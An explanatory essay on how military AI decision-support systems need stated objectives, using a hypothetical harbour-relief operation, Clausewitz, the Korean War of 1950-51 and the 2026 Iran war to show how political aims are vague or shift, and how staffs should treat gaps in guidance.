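# Specifying objectives for military AI decision-support when the aims of an operation are unsettled

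## What a planning system needs to be told, and what commanders can tell it

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to organise information, make predictions, or propose and compare options for a person who then decides. Armed forces use these systems to find targets and track supplies, and are experimenting with using them to draft and compare plans. To compare two plans, the software needs a statement of what counts as a better result. Large military operations often begin with a statement that is incomplete, that the participating governments understand differently, or that will be changed or abandoned within a month. Specifying objectives for military AI means turning what political leaders and commanders want into something software can use, and deciding what to do where they have not yet settled what they want. The subject draws on military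 planning doctrine and on decision analysis, the discipline of scoring options against stated preferences.

### What the systems do

The literature has no single agreed definition of an AI-DSS. A usable one comes from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They describe an AI-DSS as a system that performs six functions:

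- It ingests data of many kinds (sensor reports, imagery, weather, logistics returns, orders, even social media feeds) into a knowledge base that it keeps up to date.
- It generates information to suit each user's role.
- It enables users to build their own displays and workflows.
- It automates steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending an order once a human has approved it.
- It shares the knowledge base with other authorised users, filtering by classification and need to know.
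- It interfaces with older military systems, so that nobody has to retype data from one into another.

Most of this is moving information around. Aims become relevant with the second function, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples of it cover two rather different jobs. For a logistics planner, the system forecasts which units will probably run short of ammunition and offers options for resupplying them. Events will show whether the forecast was right. But when there are fewer trucks than units in need, choosing among the options means deciding which units to supply first, and stock reports don't contain the reasons for that decision.

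Other writers make a similar distinction. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses intelligence-processing systems separately from those that nominate or recommend targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines decision-support systems as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for commanders. Some systems go further and write whole plans. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) examines one of these, the experimental COA-GPT, which generates several courses of action, or candidate plans for carrying out a mission, for a staff to consider.

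A system that only describes the situation does not need an objective for the operation, though it still involves choices. For example, whoever sets the threshold on a mine detector trades false alarms against missed mines. A staff can check the system's description against what is actually in the water, but they cannot judge whether plan B is better than plan A until someone has said what the plans are supposed to achieve.

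### How widely armed forces use them

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines many data streams and older systems on one platform. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The system had about 20,000 active users in 2025. James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, said it had some 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and connected the rise with that year's war against Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences from 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and by late November the Coast Guard was pursuing the system too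 (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

NATO finalised a contract for its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, DefenseScoop reported. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), an announcement by SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium. NATO's accreditation board has cleared the system for the classified network, and the roll-out to subordinate headquarters continues. France is partly pursuing its own approach. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes Berthier, a language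 model that the French Army developed for its staff officers. Ukraine and Israel have adopted their own systems, and China is experimenting with tactical and strategic ones.

The American figures are counts of users, so an officer who opens a map is counted the same as one who asks for a ranking of plans. Most of what is public concerns targeting, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases", and described work on supply for conflicts lasting 90 or 180 days. The purpose of an operation is much harder to hold fixed over that period than during a single artillery mission.

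### From political aim to task

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and alliances decide what an operation is for and what they will commit to it. At the tactical level, units and ships carry out particular jobs. At the operational level, between these two, a headquarters arranges many tactical actions, over weeks or months, into a campaign meant to bring about the strategic result.

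Suppose two warring parties have agreed a ceasefire, and people around a harbour need relief that can only come by ship. Several governments send a joint force with the instruction to "restore safe passage" for relief ships. The approach channel may contain mines. The staff see three options: escort convoys in now, clear the channel first, or negotiate monitored passage with both parties.

Five terms describe what the staff would like to have in hand before they choose.

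| Term | Meaning | What it might be at the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | The reason the governments sent the force | Keep people ashore alive; keep the ceasefire alive |
| Objective | A definite result that serves the aim | Relief ships enter and leave unharmed |
| End state | The set of conditions which, once met, means the commander's objectives have been achieved | A surveyed channel, and a port authority that can run traffic without warships |
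| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose and end state, often with key tasks, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits | "Get relief moving without giving either party a reason to resume fighting" |
| Task | A piece of work for a particular unit | Survey the outer channel |

In a well-ordered operation, each row follows from the one above it. The captain of a survey ship can start work knowing only the task, but she needs to know the intent if one of the parties radios her to stop.

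Only the phrase "restore safe passage" came with the orders. The right-hand column is guesswork, and two competent staffs would fill it in differently. They might not even agree on who is entitled to fill it in. Germany entered a reservation to a since-superseded edition of *AJP-3.2*, NATO's doctrine for land operations, insisting that an end state is the North Atlantic Council's statement of the conditions on which NATO's involvement may acceptably conclude. On this view, an end state is "by definition strategic", and no operational end state exists. American doctrine also uses the term "military end state" for the military side of a campaign. In a multinational headquarters with one shared planning tool, one officer could easily enter political conditions in a box marked "end state" while another enters military ones.

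### What an objective function is

An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a score, so that software can rank plans. Write U for the rule. In the commonest arrangement the software then scores each course of action *a* as follows:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the force adopts *a*. For each plan, the program multiplies each outcome's probability by how good the outcome is and adds up the results. It puts the plan with the highest total first. A cautious planner might consider only each plan's worst outcome instead of the average, but would still need U to identify it. At the harbour, U would have to rank prompt relief with one damaged ship above or below late relief with none.

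An officer can type the harbour problem into a language model and get a recommendation without anyone having written down a U. But if the program ranks the three options, it has behaved as if it were using some scoring, whether or not a person chose it. Giving the last option 1 point, the next 2 and the first 3 reproduces the ranking exactly, and the same method works for any consistent ranking of a list of plans. (If the program places escorts above clearance, clearance above negotiation and negotiation above escorts, no scoring fits, but it has not produced a ranking either.) The scoring might come from patterns in the training data, the wording of the question, or a default such as favouring the fastest plan. The staff cannot work out the hidden objective from the answer, because many different views about outcomes, combined with different guesses about mines, would put the same plan on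 top.

Asking for an unranked list of plans helps only to a limited extent. There are an enormous number of possible plans for opening a harbour, and a program that returns three has already discarded the rest by some standard. If one plan is faster, safer and better for the ceasefire than another, it is the better choice regardless of how much each of these matters. But someone still has to specify that plans should be compared on speed, safety and their effect on the ceasefire.

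Problems that look purely technical can also depend on what the commander wants to achieve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the right weapon for a given building depends on whether the commander wants to put it out of use temporarily or permanently, or to destroy its contents.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's main case study, the 72-hour cycle by which a joint force plans a day's air missions, shows where the objective usually comes from. They judge one of the later steps, which allocates aircraft and other assets across missions, to be ideal for software, and compare it to the routing algorithms of FedEx, UPS and Amazon. But a delivery company decides what it wants before the algorithm runs. In the air cycle, this happens in an opening 12-hour stage called "Objectives & Guidance", which produces a written directive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco exclude this stage because they consider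 it primarily strategic planning. That is a fair way to limit the study, but the gains they expect in later steps depend on someone having already set priorities clear enough to sort by.

### Missing facts and unsettled aims

A headquarters can be unsure about either term in the formula, P or U. Whether the channel will be mined is a question about P. A survey ship can reduce this uncertainty, and so can records of where vessels have recently passed unharmed. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of uncertainty that nobody can fully eliminate. But that is still a question about what will happen, and a planner can assign probabilities to the possible answers, even if they are rough.

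Surveying the channel cannot settle how much delay to accept for greater safety. Suppose the staff had perfect foresight and knew where every mine lies and what both parties will do. Escorted convoys will bring relief soonest, but one ship will be damaged. Clearing the channel will protect every ship, but people ashore will go short for longer. Negotiation will be slow to start but will leave the ceasefire stronger. Even with all this known, "restore safe passage" does not determine which plan to choose. An aim is underspecified if it fails to settle which available course of action is better even when all the facts are known. A reading is one complete way of filling in such an aim, precise enough to rank the courses of action. For example, a reading that puts relieving hunger ashore above everything else favours the escorts, while one on which no relief ship may be lost favours clearance.

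This affects where an armed force should direct its effort. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle in their two case studies, ammunition resupply and air tasking, is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. That seems right for those cases, where the priorities are already given. The conclusion does not apply to the harbour, where better data would improve the forecast for each option but would not settle which one to choose.

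Doubt about facts and doubt about aims are harder to separate in practice. Sometimes the governments have settled an aim and the staff simply haven't heard. The staff are then missing a fact, namely what someone else decided, and a telephone call can supply it. If nobody has settled the aim, the same call asks for a decision, which the governments may be unable to give because a vague phrase may be all they could agree on. Facts can also make an unsettled aim harmless. If the survey finds no mines, there is little reason to clear the channel first, and planners can drop that option without deciding how much delay matters. They would still have to choose between armed escorts and a negotiated arrangement.

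Software can also make it harder to distinguish orders from interpretations of them. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), an essay by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith, argues that AI can shape how people interpret purposes as well as the means they use to pursue them. A staff officer who asks a language model what "restore safe passage" requires will get a fluent answer that includes an interpretation of the phrase. If that interpretation goes into the planning file under "mission analysis", it will look like something the staff found in their orders.

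The harbour commander can tell a planning system which ships she has, which options she is willing to consider, and her best estimate of the mine threat. She can also state constraints, which are limits that a plan may not cross however well it scores otherwise, such as staying out of waters that the ceasefire closes to her. She can't report how much delay her governments would accept for a given reduction in danger, because they have not decided. If she enters a number anyway, the software will rank the three options, and the ranking will look exactly as it would if the governments had chosen that number.

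## How the aims of an operation change while it is under way

Suppose the governments behind the harbour force agreed how much delay they would accept to make the channel safer. The commander could then justifiably enter their number, but it might soon be out of date. Governments have often expanded their aims after a victory and reduced them after a setback, and sometimes they end up fighting for something nobody listed at the start.

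### Clausewitz on the political object

The classic account is *On War* (1832), an unfinished book by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He argues in Book One, Chapter 1 that the "political object", which is what a government wants out of a war, determines both the military objective and how much effort to spend on it. A state that wants something small should not fight as if its survival were at stake.

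*Clausewitz and Civil–Military Relations* (Edinburgh University Press, 2019) uses this argument to criticise a practice common in American and British government, where politicians choose the goals and then leave the military to plan the operation. Commanders tend to think overwhelming force is safer, so they may use far more of it than the goal is worth. A planning tool designed to take in an objective at the start and return a plan at the end adopts the same division of labour.

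In Chapter 2 of Book One, Clausewitz adds that events during a war can greatly alter the political object or change it altogether. He also says that once the effort exceeds the value of the object, the state must renounce the object and make peace. An economist would count only the effort still to come, since stopping cannot recover what the state has already spent. Because the enemy strongly influences how much effort is needed, a government may have to abandon an object it values as much as before.

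Later, in Book Eight, Chapter 2, Clausewitz insists that nobody in his senses starts a war without being clear about what he intends to achieve. The two passages are compatible, because a government can be clear about its aim in June and want something else by October. But they support different complaints, one that a government never decided what it wanted and the other that it changed its mind. Commentators on recent wars don't always say which complaint they are making.

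### Korea, 1950 to 1951

On 25 June 1950 North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided Korea since 1945. Two days later the UN Security Council recommended in Resolution 83 that member states help South Korea "repel the armed attack" and "restore international peace and security in the area". The first aim had an obvious stopping point at the parallel, but the second had none on the map. On 29 June the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, took the narrower meaning, saying that the purpose was solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion.

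In mid-July, with the defenders still retreating, President Truman asked for a study of what to do if they got back to the 38th parallel. On 11 September he approved the resulting secret National Security Council paper, NSC 81/1. Under the paper, the UN commander, Douglas MacArthur, could expect permission to operate in the north and destroy the North Korean army, provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered or announced that they would. NSC 81/1 left open the larger question of unifying the country. Final decisions would depend on what Moscow and Beijing did, on agreement with friendly governments, and on the risk of general war.

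MacArthur landed troops behind the North Korean lines at Inchon on 15 September and retook Seoul by the end of the month. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs of Staff made destroying the North Korean armed forces his military objective, subject to the conditions in NSC 81/1. On 7 October the UN General Assembly, in Resolution 376(V), recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea, and elections for a unified, independent and democratic government. The Assembly did not explicitly authorize troops to cross the parallel, but American units crossed it that week. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs loosened their own condition. If Chinese units appeared without warning, MacArthur was to continue as long as he judged that he had a reasonable chance of success.

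Chinese troops began entering Korea in strength later in October. Their offensive at the end of November drove the UN forces back across the parallel, and MacArthur reported that he faced "an entirely new war". In early December Truman met the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who was anxious to keep the war from spreading, and the two said they were ready to negotiate. On 14 December the General Assembly asked for a three-person group to seek a basis for a ceasefire. Seoul fell in January 1951, and the UN forces recovered it in March. MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war, publicly threatened China while Truman was preparing an offer of talks, and Truman dismissed him on 11 April.

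NSC 48/5, which Truman approved on 17 May 1951, set out the new aim. It kept a unified Korea as the ultimate objective, to be pursued by political means. The current objective was a settlement that ended the fighting and left South Korea with authority up to a defensible line not substantially below the 38th parallel. The Joint Chiefs rewrote the theatre commander's orders to match at the end of the month, and armistice talks opened on 10 July. In just over a year, Washington's aim had changed from restoring the border to unifying the country, and then to a settlement near the original border.

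It is not obvious that American preferences changed much during all this. The UN had favoured a unified Korea since 1947, and American officials still did in May 1951. What had changed was the price. Some invented scores show how far that alone could go. Give a unified Korea 1, the old border 0.6, and a war with China −3. If *p* is the probability that China intervenes, going north is better than stopping whenever

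(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−3) > 0.6, which means *p* < 0.1.

On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that Chinese intervention was very unlikely. With these scores, that estimate favours going north, and the events of November favour stopping. In the formula for ranking plans, only the probabilities (P) changed, not the scores (U). But a rule that copied MacArthur's orders and gave points only for destroying the North Korean army would have needed replacing by Christmas. Whether an aim changes therefore depends partly on the level at which someone wrote it down. Officials in Washington had not agreed on scores like these, and they disagreed about how much unification was worth.

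### The war with Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. President Trump announced them in an eight-minute video. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, finds four military objectives in it:

1. preventing Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon;
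2. destroying its missiles and the sites that produce them;
3. degrading its network of proxy forces abroad;
4. annihilating its navy.

Trump also wanted regime change from within, a political outcome he did not list as a military task. He told Iranians that "the hour of your freedom is at hand". The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The administration maintains that its aims were settled from the outset. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury*, a page of statements that officials made between 2 and 10 March, describes the objectives as "unchanged, unambiguous, and consistent". The statements themselves overlap without matching. Eight of them are specific enough to compare:

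| Date in March | Speaker | Missiles | Navy | Nuclear weapon | Proxy forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | President Trump | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Secretary of State Rubio | yes | yes | – | – |
| 3 | Rubio | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 4 | General Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | yes | yes | – | – |
| 4 | Press Secretary Leavitt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | Rubio | yes | yes | – | – |
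| 10 | Secretary of War Hegseth | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 10 | Leavitt | yes | – | yes | yes |

The omission of an objective from a statement can mean very little. The White House trimmed many of the quotations, a general may leave policy to politicians, and Leavitt may have left out the navy because little of it remained. Every statement mentions missiles. The administration's claim is therefore fair if it means that officials kept drawing on one short list, but it is harder to defend as a claim about priorities. On 2 March Vice President Vance called the nuclear question the "primary objective" and the regime's fate "incidental", while on the same day Rubio described the missiles and the navy as "the clear objective of this mission". A planner who took Rubio's version literally would not count cutting off arms to militias as progress, and one who worked from Leavitt's list of 10 March would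 not count sinking a warship.

The list of objectives also changed. According to AP's review *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026), officials sometimes named Iran's defence industry as a separate objective and sometimes left it out. In March Trump added the protection of Middle Eastern allies. Officials gave fewer updates about the proxy forces as the months passed, and regime change is not among the objectives the review assesses in late August.

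Iran's response led to the largest addition to the American aims. Before the war, about 20 per cent of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait to most traffic, and fuel and fertiliser prices rose. Reopening the strait became one of the main American aims, although AP notes that it was not among the original ones. On 19 March, American forces began an air campaign to reopen it. A ceasefire followed in April, then an American blockade of Iranian ports, and in early May a short-lived operation to escort merchant ships.

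In mid-June the two governments reached a preliminary agreement. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that it would end the fighting and open the strait but left the fate of the nuclear programme to further talks. The text that Trump signed on 17 June did include some nuclear terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons, according to AP's August review. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran was also to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and that the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely.

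The agreement collapsed on 8 July, after attacks on commercial ships in the strait. By 20 July American strikes had spread across the country, and Abraham asked in the Gulf News article *Has the US quietly changed its objectives in Iran?* whether Washington had moved from protecting shipping to weakening Iran's armed forces in general. A month later, in *The great irony of Trump’s Iran war*, Stephen N R described in the same newspaper how the aims had instead narrowed from regime change to restoring the strait to its pre-war condition. In mid-November commercial traffic there was still about 65 per cent below its pre-war level.

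Schmitt (2026) makes the fullest case against the administration in *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*. Schmitt, who also considers the war unlawful, writes that different officials "asserted, abandoned, and reasserted" regime change, nuclear denial, the destruction of Iran's forces and access to the strait. His best argument is that these shifts make planning harder. Clausewitz advised an attacker to direct force at the enemy's "centre of gravity", the thing on which everything else depends, and Schmitt points out that its location varies with the attacker's aim. It would be the enriched uranium and the nuclear facilities if the aim were nuclear denial, and the governing system if the aim were regime change. A staff that doesn't know which of these aims it serves will spread its effort across targets for both and perhaps achieve neither.

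The administration could reply that the objectives of an operation differ from the aims of a war. It declared Epic Fury over in the spring, so it could say that the four objectives held throughout the operation and that opening the strait was a later aim. The dates don't quite support this, because the air campaign to open the strait began before Epic Fury ended. But the distinction does weaken the critics' evidence, most of which consists of speeches about the war rather than orders for the operation.

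Nieberg and Slayton (2026) reported in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* that the Defense Department's Inspector General had told Congress, in a review of the war's costs, that the full mission statement is classified. They also noted that Hegseth and Caine had described the aim differently at the same press conference in March. Hegseth spoke of destroying weapons and infrastructure so that Iran could not acquire nuclear arms, while Caine spoke of Iran's ability "to conduct and sustain combat operations". The public summary in the Department of War Inspector General's *Overseas Contingency Operations* describes the mission as taking apart the "security apparatus" of Iran's government and removing any imminent danger to America and its allies. The summary does not mention missiles, the navy, uranium or the strait, and "security apparatus" could cover anything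 from air defences to the police.

### What makes aims move

Success tends to widen aims, because a force that has just won can pursue goals that were out of reach before, and stopping looks like a waste. Korea after Inchon is the usual example, although Truman commissioned the study of what to do at the 38th parallel while his troops were still losing. The idea of going north therefore predated Inchon, but the victory made it practical and weakened the people who argued against it. Iran gives little support for this pattern, because the most ambitious aim, regime change, was there on the first day.

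In both wars, aims narrowed because the demands of fighting grew. After China entered the Korean War, unifying Korea would have demanded too much. In 2026 American stocks of important weapons ran down, and AP reported that by late August the administration had turned from further strikes to economic pressure. A munitions shortage leaves a government's wishes unchanged but limits which of them its staff can plan for.

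An adversary can also create an aim. The United States wanted the Strait of Hormuz open long before February, but had no reason to list this as an objective because the strait was already open. Lists of objectives usually record what a government wants to change and leave out what it wants to keep. If a staff had used software to score plans on only the four objectives of 28 February, a plan that led Iran to close the strait would have lost no points for it. A better forecast of Iran's reaction would not have helped, because the scoring rule did not count that damage. At the harbour, the objective "restore safe passage" leaves out the ceasefire and the port's fuel tanks, though the governments would be appalled to lose either.

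Allies bargain over aims and also act on their own. South Korean troops were across the 38th parallel on 1 October 1950, before the General Assembly had voted, and Attlee later pressed for limits. In 2026, CSIS observes, the Israeli prime minister appeared to claim responsibility for the strikes on Iran's leaders, while Trump did not. That is consistent with two governments dividing the work towards a shared aim, but about equally consistent with their wanting different things. A shared plan can hide such differences for a while, because each ally can join for its own reasons until those reasons lead the allies to favour different next steps.

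Finally, the means available can lead leaders to adopt new aims. Clausewitz writes in Book One, Chapter 1 that the political aim must adapt to its chosen means and may change radically in the process. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, a later article by Schmitt, describes a modern case. American aircraft struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure that measures effort rather than progress. They later turned to the infrastructure behind the attacks on shipping, and commanders intensified or halted the strikes at will, all with essentially the same forces. Schmitt argues that this flexibility makes air power politically useful but also makes it tempting to use where it is ill-suited. When the target list is so easy to change, leaders can take up a new aim before anyone has asked whether bombing can achieve it.

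These five causes are hard to separate in any one decision. The American turn towards the strait, for example, involved the adversary, the cost of fuel at home and a force that could start on the new task immediately. The cases are evidence that each cause operates, but they aren't enough to estimate how much each contributes.

### Filling in, trading off and replacing

People use "changing the aim" to describe three different things, and a staff needs to know which one has happened. We can distinguish them fairly precisely by using readings, where a reading is one complete way of filling in a vague aim. Let R be the set of readings that the governments' words allow.

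Filling in an aim removes readings from R and adds none. If the governments tell the harbour commander that "safe passage" means losing no relief ship, they rule out the readings on which some losses are acceptable for the sake of speed. Anything that satisfies the new instruction also satisfies the old one, so the commander can keep her earlier analysis and discard the parts that no longer apply. Philosophers have worked out accounts of when it is reasonable to fill in an aim this way.

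In a trade-off, the government keeps both aims but accepts less of one to get more of the other. The June agreement with Iran was mostly of this sort. Washington still wanted an open strait and an Iran without nuclear weapons, but it took the promise of the first immediately and postponed most of the second. It would be a mistake to infer from such a bargain how much a government values each aim and then give that figure to a planning system. The terms also depended on what Iran would accept and how long each side could hold out, so a weak bargaining position would look like a low valuation.

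Replacing an aim adds a reading that was not in R. Unifying Korea by force requires one government for the whole peninsula, and a settlement near the parallel leaves two, so the second aim cannot be an interpretation of the first. After a replacement, a staff has to revisit decisions it had already made, because an option that did badly under the old aim may be the best one under the new aim. At the harbour, if the government decided to preserve the ceasefire above all, even if the port stayed shut for a month, her staff would have to reconsider plans they had rejected on the first morning.

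Whether a step fills in an aim or replaces it can be a matter of political dispute. Supporters of the October 1950 resolution could say that it merely filled in the June one, since there would be no lasting "peace and security in the area" while the North Korean army could regroup behind the parallel. The wording alone gave them a case, but Acheson's explanation of 29 June contradicted it, because he had expressly limited the purpose to restoring the earlier position. Forty years later the Security Council used the same phrase in Resolution 678, which authorised force against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. In 1991 the American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and stopped, leaving the government in Baghdad in place. The phrase had accompanied both a march into the aggressor's territory to unify a country and a decision to halt well short of the aggressor's capital, so neither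 a program nor a lawyer could have worked out the right stopping point from the text.

The Strait of Hormuz fits the scheme less well. Keeping the strait seems better described as an existing aim that the published list omitted than as a new one, because American leaders would have said in February, if asked, that they minded losing it. The distinction matters in practice because a staff can uncover some missing aims in advance by asking what its leaders would hate to lose, but it can do little about aims its leaders have yet to form.

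### How far the record can be trusted

Korea and Iran are well-known examples because the aims changed, so they cannot show how often this happens. In the 1991 war against Iraq, by contrast, the central aim stayed the same. Korea and Iran do show that aims can change within weeks and more than once in the same war, and that a method requiring a fixed objective will sometimes fail in the operations where the stakes are highest.

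The papers from September 1950 suggest that Washington had a conditional policy on going north. Officials misjudged the probability of the condition, then relaxed the condition when it mattered most. A clearer statement of the aim would not have prevented the second error. The decision looked reckless once China had intervened, so it is easy to conclude in hindsight that Washington had not known what it wanted. Schmitt's criticism of the Iran war has the same problem. He wrote it in July, after the first agreement had failed, and some of what he attributes to confused aims may have come from misjudging Iran, which he also documents.

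Public statements are even weaker evidence. A president speaking about war aims addresses voters, allies, markets and the enemy at once, and has reasons to exaggerate to one and reassure another. In late August Trump called the strait "very functioning" while his administration was trying to get it reopened. A planning system given press conferences as its guidance would have to average over remarks that the speakers never meant as instructions.

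Classified documents may or may not state objectives more exactly than public ones. NSC 81/1 was more careful than anything American officials said in public that September, but it deliberately left the central question open. It did not appear in the official published record until the 1970s. The classified mission statement for Epic Fury might rank the objectives precisely enough to answer most of the critics, or it might be as vague as the Inspector General's public sentence, and people without access cannot tell which.

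## Reading the guidance and writing the commander's intent

The harbour commander's orders, whether secret or public, reach her staff as a few pages containing the words "restore safe passage". Western armed forces have set procedures for turning such orders into a plan. The US procedure is in the manual *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), and NATO's is in *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, 2026).

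Both procedures put operational design and mission analysis before any detailed comparison of options. Operational design is broad thinking about what is going on, what is wrong, and what general approach might fix it. Mission analysis is narrower and establishes what superiors have told the headquarters to do, with what forces and within what limits. The 2020 edition of JP 5-0 divides design into nine steps, from understanding the political direction to writing guidance for the planners. NATO staffs build their first design during mission analysis, but the order of work is much the same.

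### From the directive to a proposed end state

The staff begin with the guidance, which in NATO starts with the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit. The Council's planning directive sets strategic objectives, some of them military. SHAPE directs the military planning, and a joint force command plans the operation. Staffs read the directives from above to find the boundaries of the problem, look for historical precedents, and list the "issues to raise and clarify with the superior command". When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to use no more than a third of the time available, so that subordinates can have the rest. Under that advice, a headquarters with nine days has at most three for its own planning, and a question that has to go round several capitals may well take longer than that.

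Next they frame the environment by listing everyone whose behaviour matters, with each one's motives, goals and likely reaction to a military move. At the harbour the list includes the two parties to the ceasefire, the port authority and the relief agencies. It should also include the shipowners and their insurers. They can keep every ship away from a channel that the navy considers clear, so whether the channel is "safe" depends partly on what the insurers will believe.

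The staff can now define the problem, which is whatever stands between the present situation and an acceptable one. NATO offers a three-column table for this, with columns for a fact, its implications, and what to do about it. In the manual's example, a seaport can handle only limited traffic, which prevents heavy forces from deploying through it quickly, so the force should send units ahead to enlarge its capacity. The staff can fill the first two columns from information alone, but the third also requires an aim, because a force in no hurry would have no reason to enlarge the port.

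Where information is missing, the staff may make an assumption if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They may not assume away a critical problem, for instance by supposing that both parties will tolerate minesweepers. They need a branch, an alternative plan, in case an assumption proves false. Planners can easily include guesses about their own governments among these assumptions, such as "contributing nations will accept a slow start". Such guesses are more dangerous than guesses about mines because a wrong guess about mines will eventually be discovered, while a government may never learn that planners have attributed a preference to it.

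The next element is the end state, which NATO defines as a "political-strategic statement of conditions" describing an acceptable concluding situation. NATO expects the political authority, normally the Council, to supply one well before forces are committed. Germany had insisted on something close to this in its reservation to the older land doctrine. If the staff receive no usable end state, they can draft one and send it up, marked as a proposal. For the harbour it might read: "Relief ships enter, unload and leave on a regular schedule; the port authority runs traffic without foreign warships; the ceasefire holds." The governments may never have discussed the second condition, which could keep the force there for a year.

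It is less clear how far a headquarters can influence the guidance it receives. NATO calls for dialogue between commanders and staffs, and provides for liaison officers at the strategic headquarters and formal requests to the higher command. But the operational level advises on the military options before anyone selects one, and a footnote describes this as its "only opportunity to influence the planning process". Read strictly, this means the harbour staff's best chance to question "safe passage" came before they had begun to analyse it.

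### When the staff disagree about the problem

Three officers at the harbour might agree on all the facts and still define the problem differently. One thinks the problem is the mines and wants the force to clear them. Another thinks it is distrust between the two parties and wants to negotiate. A third thinks it is the shrinking food supply ashore and wants convoys to sail now. Each definition leads to a different plan, so whoever writes the problem statement on the first slide more or less chooses the plan.

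The US Army developed its Army Design Methodology for cases like this. A forerunner was *Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design* (2008), a pamphlet from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command that drew on three years of seminars and wargames. It sorted problems by how far competent professionals agree about them. In a well-structured problem, they agree on what is wrong and how to fix it. In a medium-structured problem, they agree on what is wrong and the end state they want, but not on how to get there. In an ill-structured problem, they disagree about what is wrong, which end state is desirable, and how to reach it.

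Under the later Army method, a planning team describes the current situation and the one the commander wants, then tries to explain what prevents the first from becoming the second. The team writes this up as a narrative, usually with a diagram, before sketching a general approach. In mission analysis, planners start from the order and work out what it requires, whereas a team using the later method may conclude that the order describes the wrong problem, or only part of it. At the harbour, the team might report that neither party will reveal where it laid mines until it trusts the other to stay out of the port. The commander should adopt this explanation only as a hypothesis, since she may have to reframe the problem, or revisit her statement of it, once the operation has started.

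Officers gained experience of design through the wargames behind the 2008 pamphlet and the operations it drew on. Neither included a comparison with ordinary mission analysis, so they aren't evidence that design produces better plans. Design also can't give a staff authority it lacks. If the team finds that the argument about mines and trust comes from a disagreement about whether relief or the ceasefire matters more, the guidance has a gap that they can't fill by drawing another diagram.

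### Telling one gap from another

Raising an issue with a superior works if the superior has an answer, but sometimes no answer exists, or the superior can't give it. A staff that treats all gaps in the guidance alike will bother busy people with small matters and settle some large ones without asking.

The staff can start by checking whether the plausible readings of the guidance would change what the force does in the next stage. If every reading of "safe" calls for a survey of the outer channel, they can order the survey and record that the meaning of "safe" is still open.

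If the answers would make a difference, the staff check the wording of the guidance. Guidance is incomplete if it doesn't address the point, vague if it addresses the point without setting a clear limit, and conflicting if two instructions favour different plans. The staff also need to know why the problem is there. The author may have overlooked it, someone might not have agreed to clearer wording, an answer may exist that the staff are not allowed to see, or nobody may have formed a view. The staff can rarely tell which from the wording, so they have to send a question up the chain of command and judge from the reply.

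| Gap | How to recognise it | Response | Example at the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The guidance is silent on a point that affects the choice | Ask | How long must passage stay open? |
| Vague | The words cover the point but draw no line | Ask, and propose a line | How much danger is still "safe"? |
| Conflicting | Two instructions favour different plans | Escalate to an authority over both | One government wants ships in at once; another forbids its crews to enter unsurveyed water |
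| Deliberately ambiguous | The authors noticed the gap and kept the wording | Leave open, and take steps that suit every reading | Whose permission do ships need to enter? |
| Withheld | Someone has decided but will not say | Ask for a limit that the staff may know | A government holding secret talks wants warships kept away from one pier |
| Not yet formed | Nobody has decided | Propose options with their consequences | How much delay is worth how much safety for the crews? |

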